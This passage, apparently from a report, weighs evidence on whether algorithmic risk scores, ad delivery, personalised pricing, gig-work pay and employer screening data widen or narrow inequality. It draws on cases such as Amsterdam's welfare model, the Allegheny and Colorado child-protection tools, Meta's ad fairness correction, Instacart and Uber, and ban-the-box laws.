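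This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap between full-time parents and other people grew, as did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. The same conflict between measures arose over COMPAS.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications for about three months. The bias came back, mostly in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model mostly led to more investigations and hardly improved the share that found a problem. The city shelved it that November.

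The excess of investigations has a fairly clear cause. More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, whereas the city's staff normally flagged about 7 per cent. A score learned from the first population is too high for the second. If the true rate were 7 per cent and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean

odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

or a chance of only about 9 per cent that an application deserved investigation. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier data, and chance may have played a part in so short a trial.

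The city then went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. Before the pilot, they had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones, so the pilot did not show that software is less fair than people. Smart Check did show that a careful correction on old data can fail on new applicants, which the city would not have known without a live trial.

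### The case for automated checks

Welfare agencies do lose a great deal of money. The DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25 through fraud and error. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, points out that the US programme of unemployment aid during the pandemic had an improper payment rate of 36 per cent, which includes mistakes as well as fraud. Money lost this way is not available to other claimants, and large losses can weaken public support for benefits.

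Fraud in Universal Credit advances fell steeply after 2020, but Trendall reports that the department's model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by finding about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department's other controls accounted for most of the improvement. However, before the department introduced the model, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a meeting in person, which must have burdened honest claimants too.

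Checking people at random might be fairer. Random checks expose every group equally, and their results show how common mistakes are, but they mostly reach people who have done nothing wrong. The DWP says its advances model is about three times better than a control group at finding high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*.

To see who gains from that improvement, suppose there are two groups of equal size. Random checks find a problem in 2 per cent of cases, and checks on people selected by a model find one in 6 per cent. These rates are the same in both groups, but 70 per cent of the people the model selects come from Group A.

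| | Checks | Problems found | Innocent people checked in Group A | Innocent people checked in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 60 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| Model, same number of problems found | 1,000 | 60 | 658 | 282 |
| Model, same number of checks | 3,000 | 180 | 1,974 | 846 |

Even Group A is better off than under random selection if the agency uses the model to make fewer checks, although it still bears most of the burden. It is worse off if the agency keeps making 3,000 checks. The effect on inequality therefore depends partly on staffing decisions. Amsterdam intended to make fewer checks but made more, and Britain has hired thousands of people to carry out reviews.

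Governments also defend these systems by saying that an official makes the final decision. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. An official may also clear someone only after that person has waited weeks for money or let an investigator into their home. Still, human judgement can make a large difference, and the best evidence for this comes from child protection.

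### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports that a child may be at risk, an American child protection agency has to decide whether to investigate. An investigation can save a child from serious harm, but it can also frighten a family and end with the child in foster care. About 37 per cent of American children go through at least one investigation before they turn 18.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a screening tool in August 2016. It uses linked public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home, and shows hotline staff a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. Eubanks objected that the tool treats poverty as bad parenting because its records come largely from public services. Removal is also the agency's own decision and an imperfect label for abuse. The Associated Press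 reported in 2022 that families may not know they have a score.

Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, concedes that the data are biased but told StateScoop that such tools help staff make "less biased decisions than gut alone". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) tested this in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* by comparing decisions before and after 2016. They studied reports of neglect because the law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse whatever the score. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child rather than a white one. The gap was 6 points among reports with the same score, which the researchers calculated in retrospect.

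After the tool was introduced, the overall gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check whether some other change in 2016 explained this, the researchers compared neglect reports with the abuse reports that the tool could not affect, and found a similar result for removals. The rates of needless investigations and missed cases fell for both groups, though the researchers define both rates by later removals, which the county decides on. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool under contract with the county.

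Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion than Rittenhouse and colleagues, finding that the tool left racial and socioeconomic disparities unchanged. The two teams used different methods, and a change of about three points is small enough for the choice of method to affect the result. Neither team found that the gap had widened. Fogliato and De-Arteaga also found that disparities would have been substantially larger if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Staff were less likely to follow scores that were wrong because of a technical fault, which suggests that they were also using other information.

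### The Colorado trial

A before-and-after comparison can miss some other change, so a randomised trial is better evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, run between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six social workers discussed each report. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of the families, and were free to ignore it.

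The score estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years, from under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 to 48 per cent at 20. It did not use race, and it relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. Relying on past contact could create a feedback loop, in which one investigation raises the score and makes another more likely.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency does not produce. Among children whose families workers could look up, hospital visits for injuries fell by 29 per cent, from an average of 0.21 per child to 0.15. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent. This result covers the 3,431 children from the first year of the trial. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance, but including the later children did not change the conclusion.

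With the score, the teams chose different families to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not. Notes from the meetings suggest that this was because the workers paid more attention to what the caller had just reported once the family's history was summed up in one number. Since high scores did not lead to more investigations, the feedback loop had little chance to start.

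Harm fell most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, and the gaps between these groups and other children shrank by 50 to 80 per cent. No single gap shrank by a statistically significant amount, but there was strong evidence that at least one had changed.

The effect on investigations of Black children was large but rests on few cases. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores, but the rates were about the same when they did see it. The county is 92 per cent white, and the trial included only about 170 Black children. Some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, in which case a different decision about one child would change the group's rate by more than four percentage points. Allegheny, where over half of the reports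 involve a Black child, is a better place to measure racial gaps, and the improvement there was much smaller.

Grimon and Mills estimate that following the algorithm alone would have increased disparities in investigations for Hispanic and low-income children. This supports part of Eubanks's objection, because the records seem to overstate risk in some disadvantaged families. But workers who could see the score and knew what it left out avoided that increase.

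*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial in Northampton County that tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. The trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities had widened. Reports may have fallen partly because more children no longer lived with the parents who had been reported. A count of reports can't show whether those children were better off in foster care.

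## Adverts, prices and wages set from personal data

Companies can use personal data to make many small decisions, such as who sees a job advert or how much each shopper pays for the same groceries. The people affected usually don't know about these decisions, unlike a family under investigation by a child protection agency. Outsiders can detect unequal treatment only by comparing what many people saw, paid or earned. Researchers have done this well for adverts, but less thoroughly for prices and wages.

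### Who decides who sees an advert

On a platform such as Facebook, the advertiser first chooses an audience, for example all adults in one state (targeting). The platform then decides which members of that audience see the advert (delivery).

Critics first objected to targeting, in which advertisers choose who can be shown an advert. In 2016 ProPublica journalists bought Facebook housing adverts that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook later settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. These limits did not change how Facebook selected which people in the targeted audience saw an advert.

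Facebook holds an auction whenever it has space to show someone an advert. The winner is the advert with the highest total value:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $1 for a click, and Facebook predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women would click. Ignoring the quality score, showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 1.5 cents, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Only men see the advert, even though the employer asked for both sexes and the predicted click rates differ by one percentage point. Real auctions vary more, so the result would be less extreme.

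Competition between advertisers can skew who sees a job advert even when the platform predicts that men and women are equally likely to respond to it. If shops bid more to reach women than men, an employer with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to show its advert to women.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to find out whether delivery alone could skew who saw them. They ran adverts that differed only in their content and linked page, with the same target audience and budget, at the same time so that all faced the same competition.

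Facebook told the researchers the sex of the people each advert reached, but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which include it. They uploaded a list of white voters from one group of areas and Black voters from another, then inferred viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. The audience for housing adverts also varied, with an estimated white share of 27 per cent for luxury rentals and 49 per cent for cheap houses to buy.

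The skew was present from the start, before many people could have reacted to the adverts. To test whether software was classifying the pictures, Ali and colleagues made some of them 98 per cent transparent, so that viewers saw a blank white square. When the adverts were aimed at all US adults, pictures with a stereotypically male theme reached an audience that was 58 per cent men, against 44 per cent for those with a female theme, counting transparent and visible pictures together. The transparent pictures had about the same effect as the visible ones, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying them automatically. The share of men also fell as budgets rose, from over 55 per cent for adverts with very low budgets to under 45 per cent for those with high budgets, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

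The researchers placed these adverts themselves, so the figures don't show how skewed a typical job advert is. The study also didn't measure who applied or was hired. But most lumber workers are already men, and showing a job advert mostly to men will tend to keep it that way. Newspapers also have skewed readerships, but a woman can buy a newspaper aimed at men, while a Facebook user has no easy way to find the adverts that the software didn't show her.

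The skew was much smaller in a real campaign. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google search adverts to promote advice and grants for small businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks, a campaign set to win as many clicks as possible showed 55 per cent of its adverts to men, counting only users whose sex Google had inferred. A second campaign, set to attract people who would go on to use the website, had no consistent skew. Men clicked more often, which may explain the difference. An advertiser can therefore affect who sees an advert just by choosing what to maximise.

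The agency then tried paying to reach men and women separately. This lowered the men's share to 52 per cent, but it raised the cost of each view and left out everyone whose sex Google didn't know. Earlier research suggests that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. When the agency included them, the adverts cost less, but the men's share returned almost to its original level. A correction based on personal data can miss people the platform knows little about.

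### Meta's settlement and its correction

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that its algorithms for housing adverts relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. The two sides settled within a week. According to the Justice Department, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. The department said the settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

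The system compares the people who actually see an advert with those who could have seen it, weighted by how many adverts of any kind they usually see. The gap between the two is the variance:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men get 40 per cent of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

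When the variance is too high, Meta changes the bids it makes for the advertiser. In the job advert example, raising the bid for women from $1 to $1.60 would make a showing worth 1.6 cents, enough to beat the rival's 1.5 cents. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive anyone's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of each user and learns which adjustments reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this succeeds, the effect is the same as if the system had used those traits directly. Meta also has to estimate people's race from their surnames and postcodes to measure the variance, so it reduces a racial gap by inferring more about people.

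One of the settlement's targets was that 80.1 per cent of housing adverts shown at least 300 times should have a racial variance of 10 per cent or less. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, found that 81.3 per cent met this limit in one reporting period. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented the reviewer's findings as progress and announced that the company would extend the system to job and credit adverts.

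Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by buying adverts in pairs. They labelled one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switches the correction on, and left the other unlabelled. None of the adverts was about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts.

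The correction met the settlement's requirement. In all 18 pairs that tested race, it brought the variance from above 10 per cent to below 10 per cent. But across all 36 pairs, corrected adverts reached about 10 per cent fewer people, and reaching each person cost about 12 per cent more. For a hair product advert that Facebook would otherwise show mostly to Black people and women, the correction narrowed the gap in four of six comparisons while reducing the number of people reached in both groups.

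The voluntary extension of the correction to job and credit adverts seemed to do little. Without the correction, 60 to 65 per cent of those who saw the hair advert were Black. The share fell to about 43 per cent when the researchers labelled the advert as housing, but only to between 55 and 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit advert. They ran this test with only one advert, so the result is weak evidence about the whole system.

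Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts showings instead of people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every advert equal weight, however often each is shown. Judging by the sizes of political adverts on Meta, leaving out the largest 19 per cent would therefore exempt 79 per cent of all showings. The researchers did not find that Meta had exploited either gap.

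Another correction, splitting a $20 advertising budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

### How personal prices can help or hurt the poor

Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to set the price they see. It can hurt or help the poor.

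Suppose a seller with no costs has six possible customers. Three are rich and would each pay up to 10, and three are poor and would each pay up to 4. If the seller must set one price, it can charge 10 and earn 30 from the rich, or charge 4 and earn 24 from everyone. It charges 10, and the poor go without. If it knows which customers are rich, it can charge them 10 and the poor 4, and earn 42. The rich pay what they paid before, and the poor can now buy.

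The poor gain less than this suggests. A buyer who pays the full amount that something is worth to them is hardly better off than one who goes without, so nearly all of the extra 12 goes to the seller. The seller also has to guess which customers are poor, and a poor customer mistaken for a rich one will still see a price of 10.

Now suppose the three poor customers have no other shop nearby and would pay up to 6, while the three better-off customers could go elsewhere and would pay only 5. With one price, the seller earns 30 by charging 5 and 18 by charging 6, so it charges 5. With personal prices, it charges the poor customers 6 and the better-off customers 5.

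In both cases the seller charges more to customers who are willing to pay more. The rich customers in the first case were willing because they had more money, and the poor customers in the second because they had nowhere else to go. To predict how personal prices affect inequality, we need to know which reason matters more in the market concerned, and what single price the seller would otherwise have charged.

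In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, tended to show lower prices to visitors it located near a rival's shop. The areas that saw the discounts had higher incomes on average. Staples apparently based the discounts on competition, not income, but poorer areas tended to have fewer rival shops. Producing this pattern took very little personal data, only an estimate of each visitor's location.

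### What companies can do and what they have done

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered several companies that sell pricing services to explain how those services use personal data. FTC staff gave their first findings in *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries* (2025). The FTC said that such companies have access to a wide range of data for tools that "can influence the price a consumer or audience sees". MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) reports that the data can include a person's precise location, browser history, mouse movements and the goods they leave unbought in an online basket.

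This shows what the tools can do, but not how many shops use them to charge people different prices, or who pays more. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a note by the law firm BCLP, observes that the staff summaries discuss only hypothetical uses. The commissioners voted three to two to release the summaries. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) complains that the outgoing majority rushed out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents.

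The best-known recent test concerns Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. In September 2025 three campaign and consumer groups asked 437 volunteers to add the same items from the same shop to their online baskets at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. At a shop in Seattle, a box of crackers cost some people $3.99 and others $4.89 (6abc, *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments*, 2025). Instacart had bought Eversight, a company that uses AI to test prices, in 2022, according to a presentation by Gardner and Gedye (2026), two people from the groups involved, also called *Same Cart Different Price*.

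Because everyone shopped at once, changes in price over time can't explain the differences. But the test doesn't show that Instacart chose a price for each person. Assigning prices at random, to see how many people still buy at the higher one, would produce the same pattern. Instacart denied using personal data to decide who saw which price. It said the programme helped retailers learn what customers would pay, much as chains charge different prices in different branches. It ended the programme on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the report came out, as Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes.

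Random prices don't single out the poor, although an extra 90 cents matters more to someone with little money. The results can still be a step towards prices that do. Say the crackers cost the shop $3 a box, and it tries both prices on equal numbers of shoppers in two districts:

| | Sold at $3.99 | Profit | Sold at $4.89 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with several shops | 500 | $495 | 50 | $94.50 |
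| District with one shop | 500 | $495 | 400 | $756 |
| Both | 1,000 | $990 | 450 | $850.50 |

If the company looks only at the totals from its random experiment, it will charge everyone $3.99. If it also knows where each shopper lives, it will keep that price in the first district and charge $4.89 in the second, where people have no alternative.

In *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of a customer's apparent income. They ran 24 automated TikTok accounts on phones that cost about $80, $500 and $920. TikTok lets advertisers target users by the price of their phones. Among adverts that stated a discount, the median discount was 45 per cent on the cheapest phone and 20 per cent on the most expensive. The median advertised price was also lower on the cheapest phone, at about $31 compared with $50.

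The researchers compared adverts for different products, and many of those that offered a discount didn't say what the product cost, so a 45 per cent discount could still leave a high price. Unlike the first pricing example, this finding therefore doesn't show that poorer customers get a lower price. Adverts also made up 34 per cent of videos on the cheapest phones and 29 per cent on the most expensive, so owners of cheap phones may spend more of their time watching adverts. That difference was not statistically significant once the researchers took age, sex and the number of videos into account.

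Sabri and colleagues also mention a 2012 case in which the travel site Orbitz ranked more expensive hotels higher for people who used Apple computers. Orbitz actually used the data this way, rather than just being able to, and the people affected were probably richer than average. However, the practice changed which hotels they saw first, not the price of a given room.

### Algorithmic wage discrimination

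Employers can use personal data to set pay, as shops use it to set prices. The legal scholar Veena Dubal, who spent years studying ride-hailing drivers in California, calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination". In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), Dubal defines it as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. Drivers could not work out why their pay rose and fell, and some compared the job to gambling. Dubal argues that this breaks with the long-standing idea of equal pay for equal work. "Discrimination" here means unequal treatment of individuals and need not be based on race or sex, although many of the drivers are immigrants or belong to racial minorities.

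Suppose a company charges £20 for each of two trips. Ann has savings and won't drive for less than £15. Bill's rent is due, and he would accept £11. If the company has to offer both the same rate, it does best to pay £15 and keep £10 in total, because at £11 only Bill would drive and it would keep £9. If it can tell them apart, it pays Ann £15 and Bill £11 and keeps £14, so Bill earns £4 less than he would at the single rate because he needs the money more.

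As with prices, personal rates can be better for the workers. If Ann wanted at least £18, the company's best single rate would be £11, and she would have no work. With personal rates, she would get £18 and Bill would still get £11.

Dubal's definition covers both this kind of personal pay and a rate that rises for everyone when it rains. The more serious accusation is that companies use what they know about a driver to find the lowest pay that driver will accept. Uber says that it doesn't use a driver's personal characteristics or past behaviour to set fares. In January 2025 the FTC asked the public whether companies were using surveillance pricing tools to set the pay of gig workers and employees.

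### What Uber's records show

The best evidence on drivers' pay comes from Britain, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps drivers use this right. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024.

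Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20 and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and then in the rest of the country. It now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, from factors that it only partly discloses. Uber also stopped telling drivers what their passengers paid, and bars them from asking. Since around the end of 2024 it has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

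After adjustment for inflation, Uber drivers' average pay fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count the time drivers spend waiting for a trip, as a British employment tribunal said they should, and do not deduct costs such as fuel. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. By that measure, pay fell 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91.

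Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited too many people. Uber doesn't pay drivers while they wait, so their waiting costs it nothing. That is a serious complaint, but it could arise under a fixed rate too, so the whole 14 per cent fall can't be attributed to dynamic pricing. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers.

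Uber says, in response to complaints, that its share of fares has been stable for years and that very high figures disappear when averaged over a week. The study partly supports this, since the average share per trip was still 25 per cent after the change. But the median rose to 29 per cent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

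The researchers also found in the records that Uber's share rose with the fare, so its average share per trip understates how much of the total fares it kept. For example, if Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34 per cent. Under the old fixed rate it would have kept £12.50. The researchers estimate that what Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

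So the records support part of what Dubal describes. Pay for similar work became more variable and harder to understand, and the company knew both sides of each transaction while the driver knew only one. The records do not establish that Uber set pay from data about individual drivers, and one result suggests that any such effect was limited. The researchers trained a model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 could not usefully predict pay in 2023, when the system changed, but one trained on 2023 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024, so most of the variation can be explained by the trip itself. Personal rates are still possible, because the variation comes largely from the difference between long and short trips, and underpaying one driver by 5 per cent on every trip would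 hardly affect the total variation. A better test would offer the same trip to several drivers at the same moment and compare the pay offered.

The study also reports that dynamic pricing made drivers less equal. Of 114 drivers with records for the whole of both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and then moved apart. This is limited evidence of growing inequality, because the researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay had gone up or down, and any two groups formed that way will move apart, even if the changes are due to luck. A comparison of two earlier years, when the rate was fixed, would show how far drivers' pay diverged without dynamic pricing. The drivers who did better had accepted somewhat more of the trips they were offered, but hours and experience made no clear difference.

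Pay gaps can also arise when a company uses the same pay formula for every driver. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), Cook, Diamond, Hall and colleagues used Uber data to study more than a million American drivers. At the time, the formula for each trip's pay ignored the driver's sex, but men still earned about 7 per cent more per hour. They drove faster, had more experience with the app and chose more profitable places and times. A pay gap between groups of drivers therefore does not by itself show that a company has used personal data against one of them.

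## Cases where more data reduces inequality

People can also be harmed when companies and agencies know too little about them. An employer that knows little about an applicant may rely on its beliefs about people of the same race or age, and an applicant who doesn't fit those beliefs may get no chance to correct them. This is probably the strongest argument against the claim that data collection deepens inequality. Economists have tested it by studying laws that limit what employers can learn about applicants.

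### Judging an applicant by the average of a group

Suppose that 40 per cent of job applicants from Group A and 20 per cent from Group B have a criminal record. An employer rejects anyone with a record, either when it reads the application form or after a final background check. Each interview costs the employer $100 and is worth $140 if it can hire the applicant.

If the application form asks about records, the employer interviews everyone who has none. If the law forbids the question until after the interview, the employer can't tell applicants in the same group apart. An applicant from Group A who has never broken the law now counts as someone with a 40 per cent chance of having a record, and a similar applicant from Group B as someone with a 20 per cent chance. Interviewing someone from Group A is worth 0.6 × $140 = $84 on average, which is less than it costs. For Group B the figure is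 0.8 × $140 = $112. The employer therefore interviews all of Group B and nobody from Group A:

| Out of 100 applicants from each group | Interviewed if the form asks | Interviewed if it can't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no record (60) | 60 | 0 |
| Group A, record (40) | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, no record (80) | 80 | 80 |
| Group B, record (20) | 0 | 20 |

Hiding the records widens the gap in interview rates from 20 percentage points to 100. The 60 people in Group A with clean records lose out. This is statistical discrimination, which doesn't require the employer to dislike Group A. American law forbids it when the groups are races, even if the averages are correct, but applicants can rarely prove why they weren't called.

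### Ban the box

Many American states and cities have passed laws that bar employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. They are known as "ban the box" laws, after the box that applicants tick. Employers can still check later, for example after a first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, because they are more likely to have a criminal record.

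*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) examines the effect of laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The researchers sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect in 2015. Each employer received a pair of applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and the researchers chose at random which applicants had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about records, so the laws changed nothing for them. Comparing them with the employers that had to remove the question helps separate the effect of the laws from other changes that year.

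"Ban the box" laws bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Among employers that asked, applicants without a record were 63 per cent more likely to get a call than those with one. White applicants to these employers received 7 per cent more calls than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43 per cent more afterwards. White men with convictions gained the most from the change, Black men with convictions gained less, and Black men without convictions lost.

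Agan and Starr think that employers overestimate how many Black applicants have convictions, and a rough calculation supports them. An earlier draft of their paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), cites an estimate that 25 per cent of Black Americans and 6 per cent of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had simply averaged their old callback rates using those shares, white applicants' advantage would have risen from 7 per cent to about 16 per cent. The shares among young male applicants are probably different, but even with shares of 50 and 10 per cent, the advantage would stay below 30 per cent.

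In *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) used a national survey from 2004 to 2014 to study whether people had jobs, rather than whether employers called them back. In places that adopted ban-the-box laws, the share of Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree who had a job fell by 3.4 percentage points. The fall was smaller where more of the population was Black, perhaps because employers there could not easily pass over so many applicants.

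Later research has weakened this result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrects errors in how Doleac and Hansen recorded the laws. The fall in employment remains in the survey they used, but a much larger survey shows no clear effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019 and found no significant effect on Black, white or Hispanic men of that age and education. For Black men, employment fell by three to four points under the laws up to 2014 and rose by about two points after that. The earlier fall came mostly from an unusually large estimate for laws covering only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang think it may be spurious.

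The field experiment is still good evidence that employers discriminate more at the first stage of hiring when they can't see criminal records. It is unclear whether Black men ended up with fewer jobs as a result. Some may have found work with employers that had never asked about records, and some employers ignored the law. In Minneapolis and St Paul, 21 per cent of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, according to a survey that Kaestner and Wang cite.

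### Bans on credit checks

Some American employers look at applicants' credit reports, which list debts and missed payments. By 2016 eleven states had restricted the practice, partly because a person who loses a job may fall behind on bills and then find it harder to get another job. Bartik and Nelson (2025) found in *Deleting a Signal* that these bans lowered Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points. Under the bans, Black workers who were hired were also 4 points more likely to lose the job involuntarily.

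Bartik and Nelson's explanation is that employers' other methods, such as interviews, are less accurate for Black applicants. They estimate that the typical error (the standard deviation) is about 60 per cent larger than for white applicants. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 in both groups. An interview measures it with an error variance of 1 for white applicants and 1.6² = 2.56 for Black applicants, and a credit report has an error variance of 1 for everyone. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the share of the variation in ability that the employer can detect is

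1 − 1 / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the error variances of the interview and the credit report. Without the credit report, the last term in the bracket drops out.

| | Interview and credit report | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 67% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 58% | 28% |

The ban removes a quarter of what the employer could tell about white applicants and half of what it could tell about Black applicants. This makes a strong Black candidate look much more like an average one, so an employer that hires only applicants who stand out will hire fewer Black candidates. It will also make more mistakes about those it does hire, which would explain the lost jobs.

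But the bans helped many of the people they were meant to help. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) uses a survey that asked households whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. After a ban, unemployed people who had failed to meet them found jobs at a rate 28 per cent higher than similar people in states without a ban. On average, they found work about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. The effect appeared only among people looking for the kinds of job the bans covered. The survey included too few Black job-seekers in states with bans to check Bartik and Nelson's result. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant change for people without money troubles, but could not rule out losses large enough to cancel the gains.

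Both findings can be right, because bans on employer credit checks affect two kinds of inequality. They help people with bad credit, who tend to be poor, but harm people whose credit report was the best evidence in their favour. *No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) reports both effects. Employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, while Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse, and employers began to ask for more education and experience instead.

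### Drug tests

If taking information away can hurt a group, adding it may help. American employers began to test workers and applicants for drugs on a large scale in the 1980s. Among workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested rose from 16 per cent in 1988 to 48 per cent in 1993. A negative test could correct a false belief about Black workers, although many people assumed that they would lose jobs because of testing. There is evidence that many people believed Black Americans used drugs far more than white Americans did, but in surveys Black and white Americans reported drug use at almost the same rate (12 and 13 per cent in the past month between 1990 and 2006).

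*Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2014) compared fourteen states whose laws encouraged testing, for example through cheaper insurance for employers, with seven that restricted it and with the states that had neither kind of law. In states that encouraged testing, the share of low-skilled Black men who worked in industries where testing was common rose by 7 to 10 per cent relative to states with neither kind of law, and by up to 30 per cent relative to states that restricted testing. Their wages rose by 3 to 4 per cent relative to the first group and by about 12 per cent relative to the second. More of them also had health insurance and pensions through work. Wozniak told Mic, for *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*, that Black men had moved from worse jobs into better ones, while their overall employment rate had not changed.

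Wozniak could see the laws but not which employers tested for drugs, so the estimates are valid only if no other difference between the two groups of states affected Black workers. Wozniak also couldn't determine whether employers had mistaken beliefs about drug use or knew less about Black applicants.

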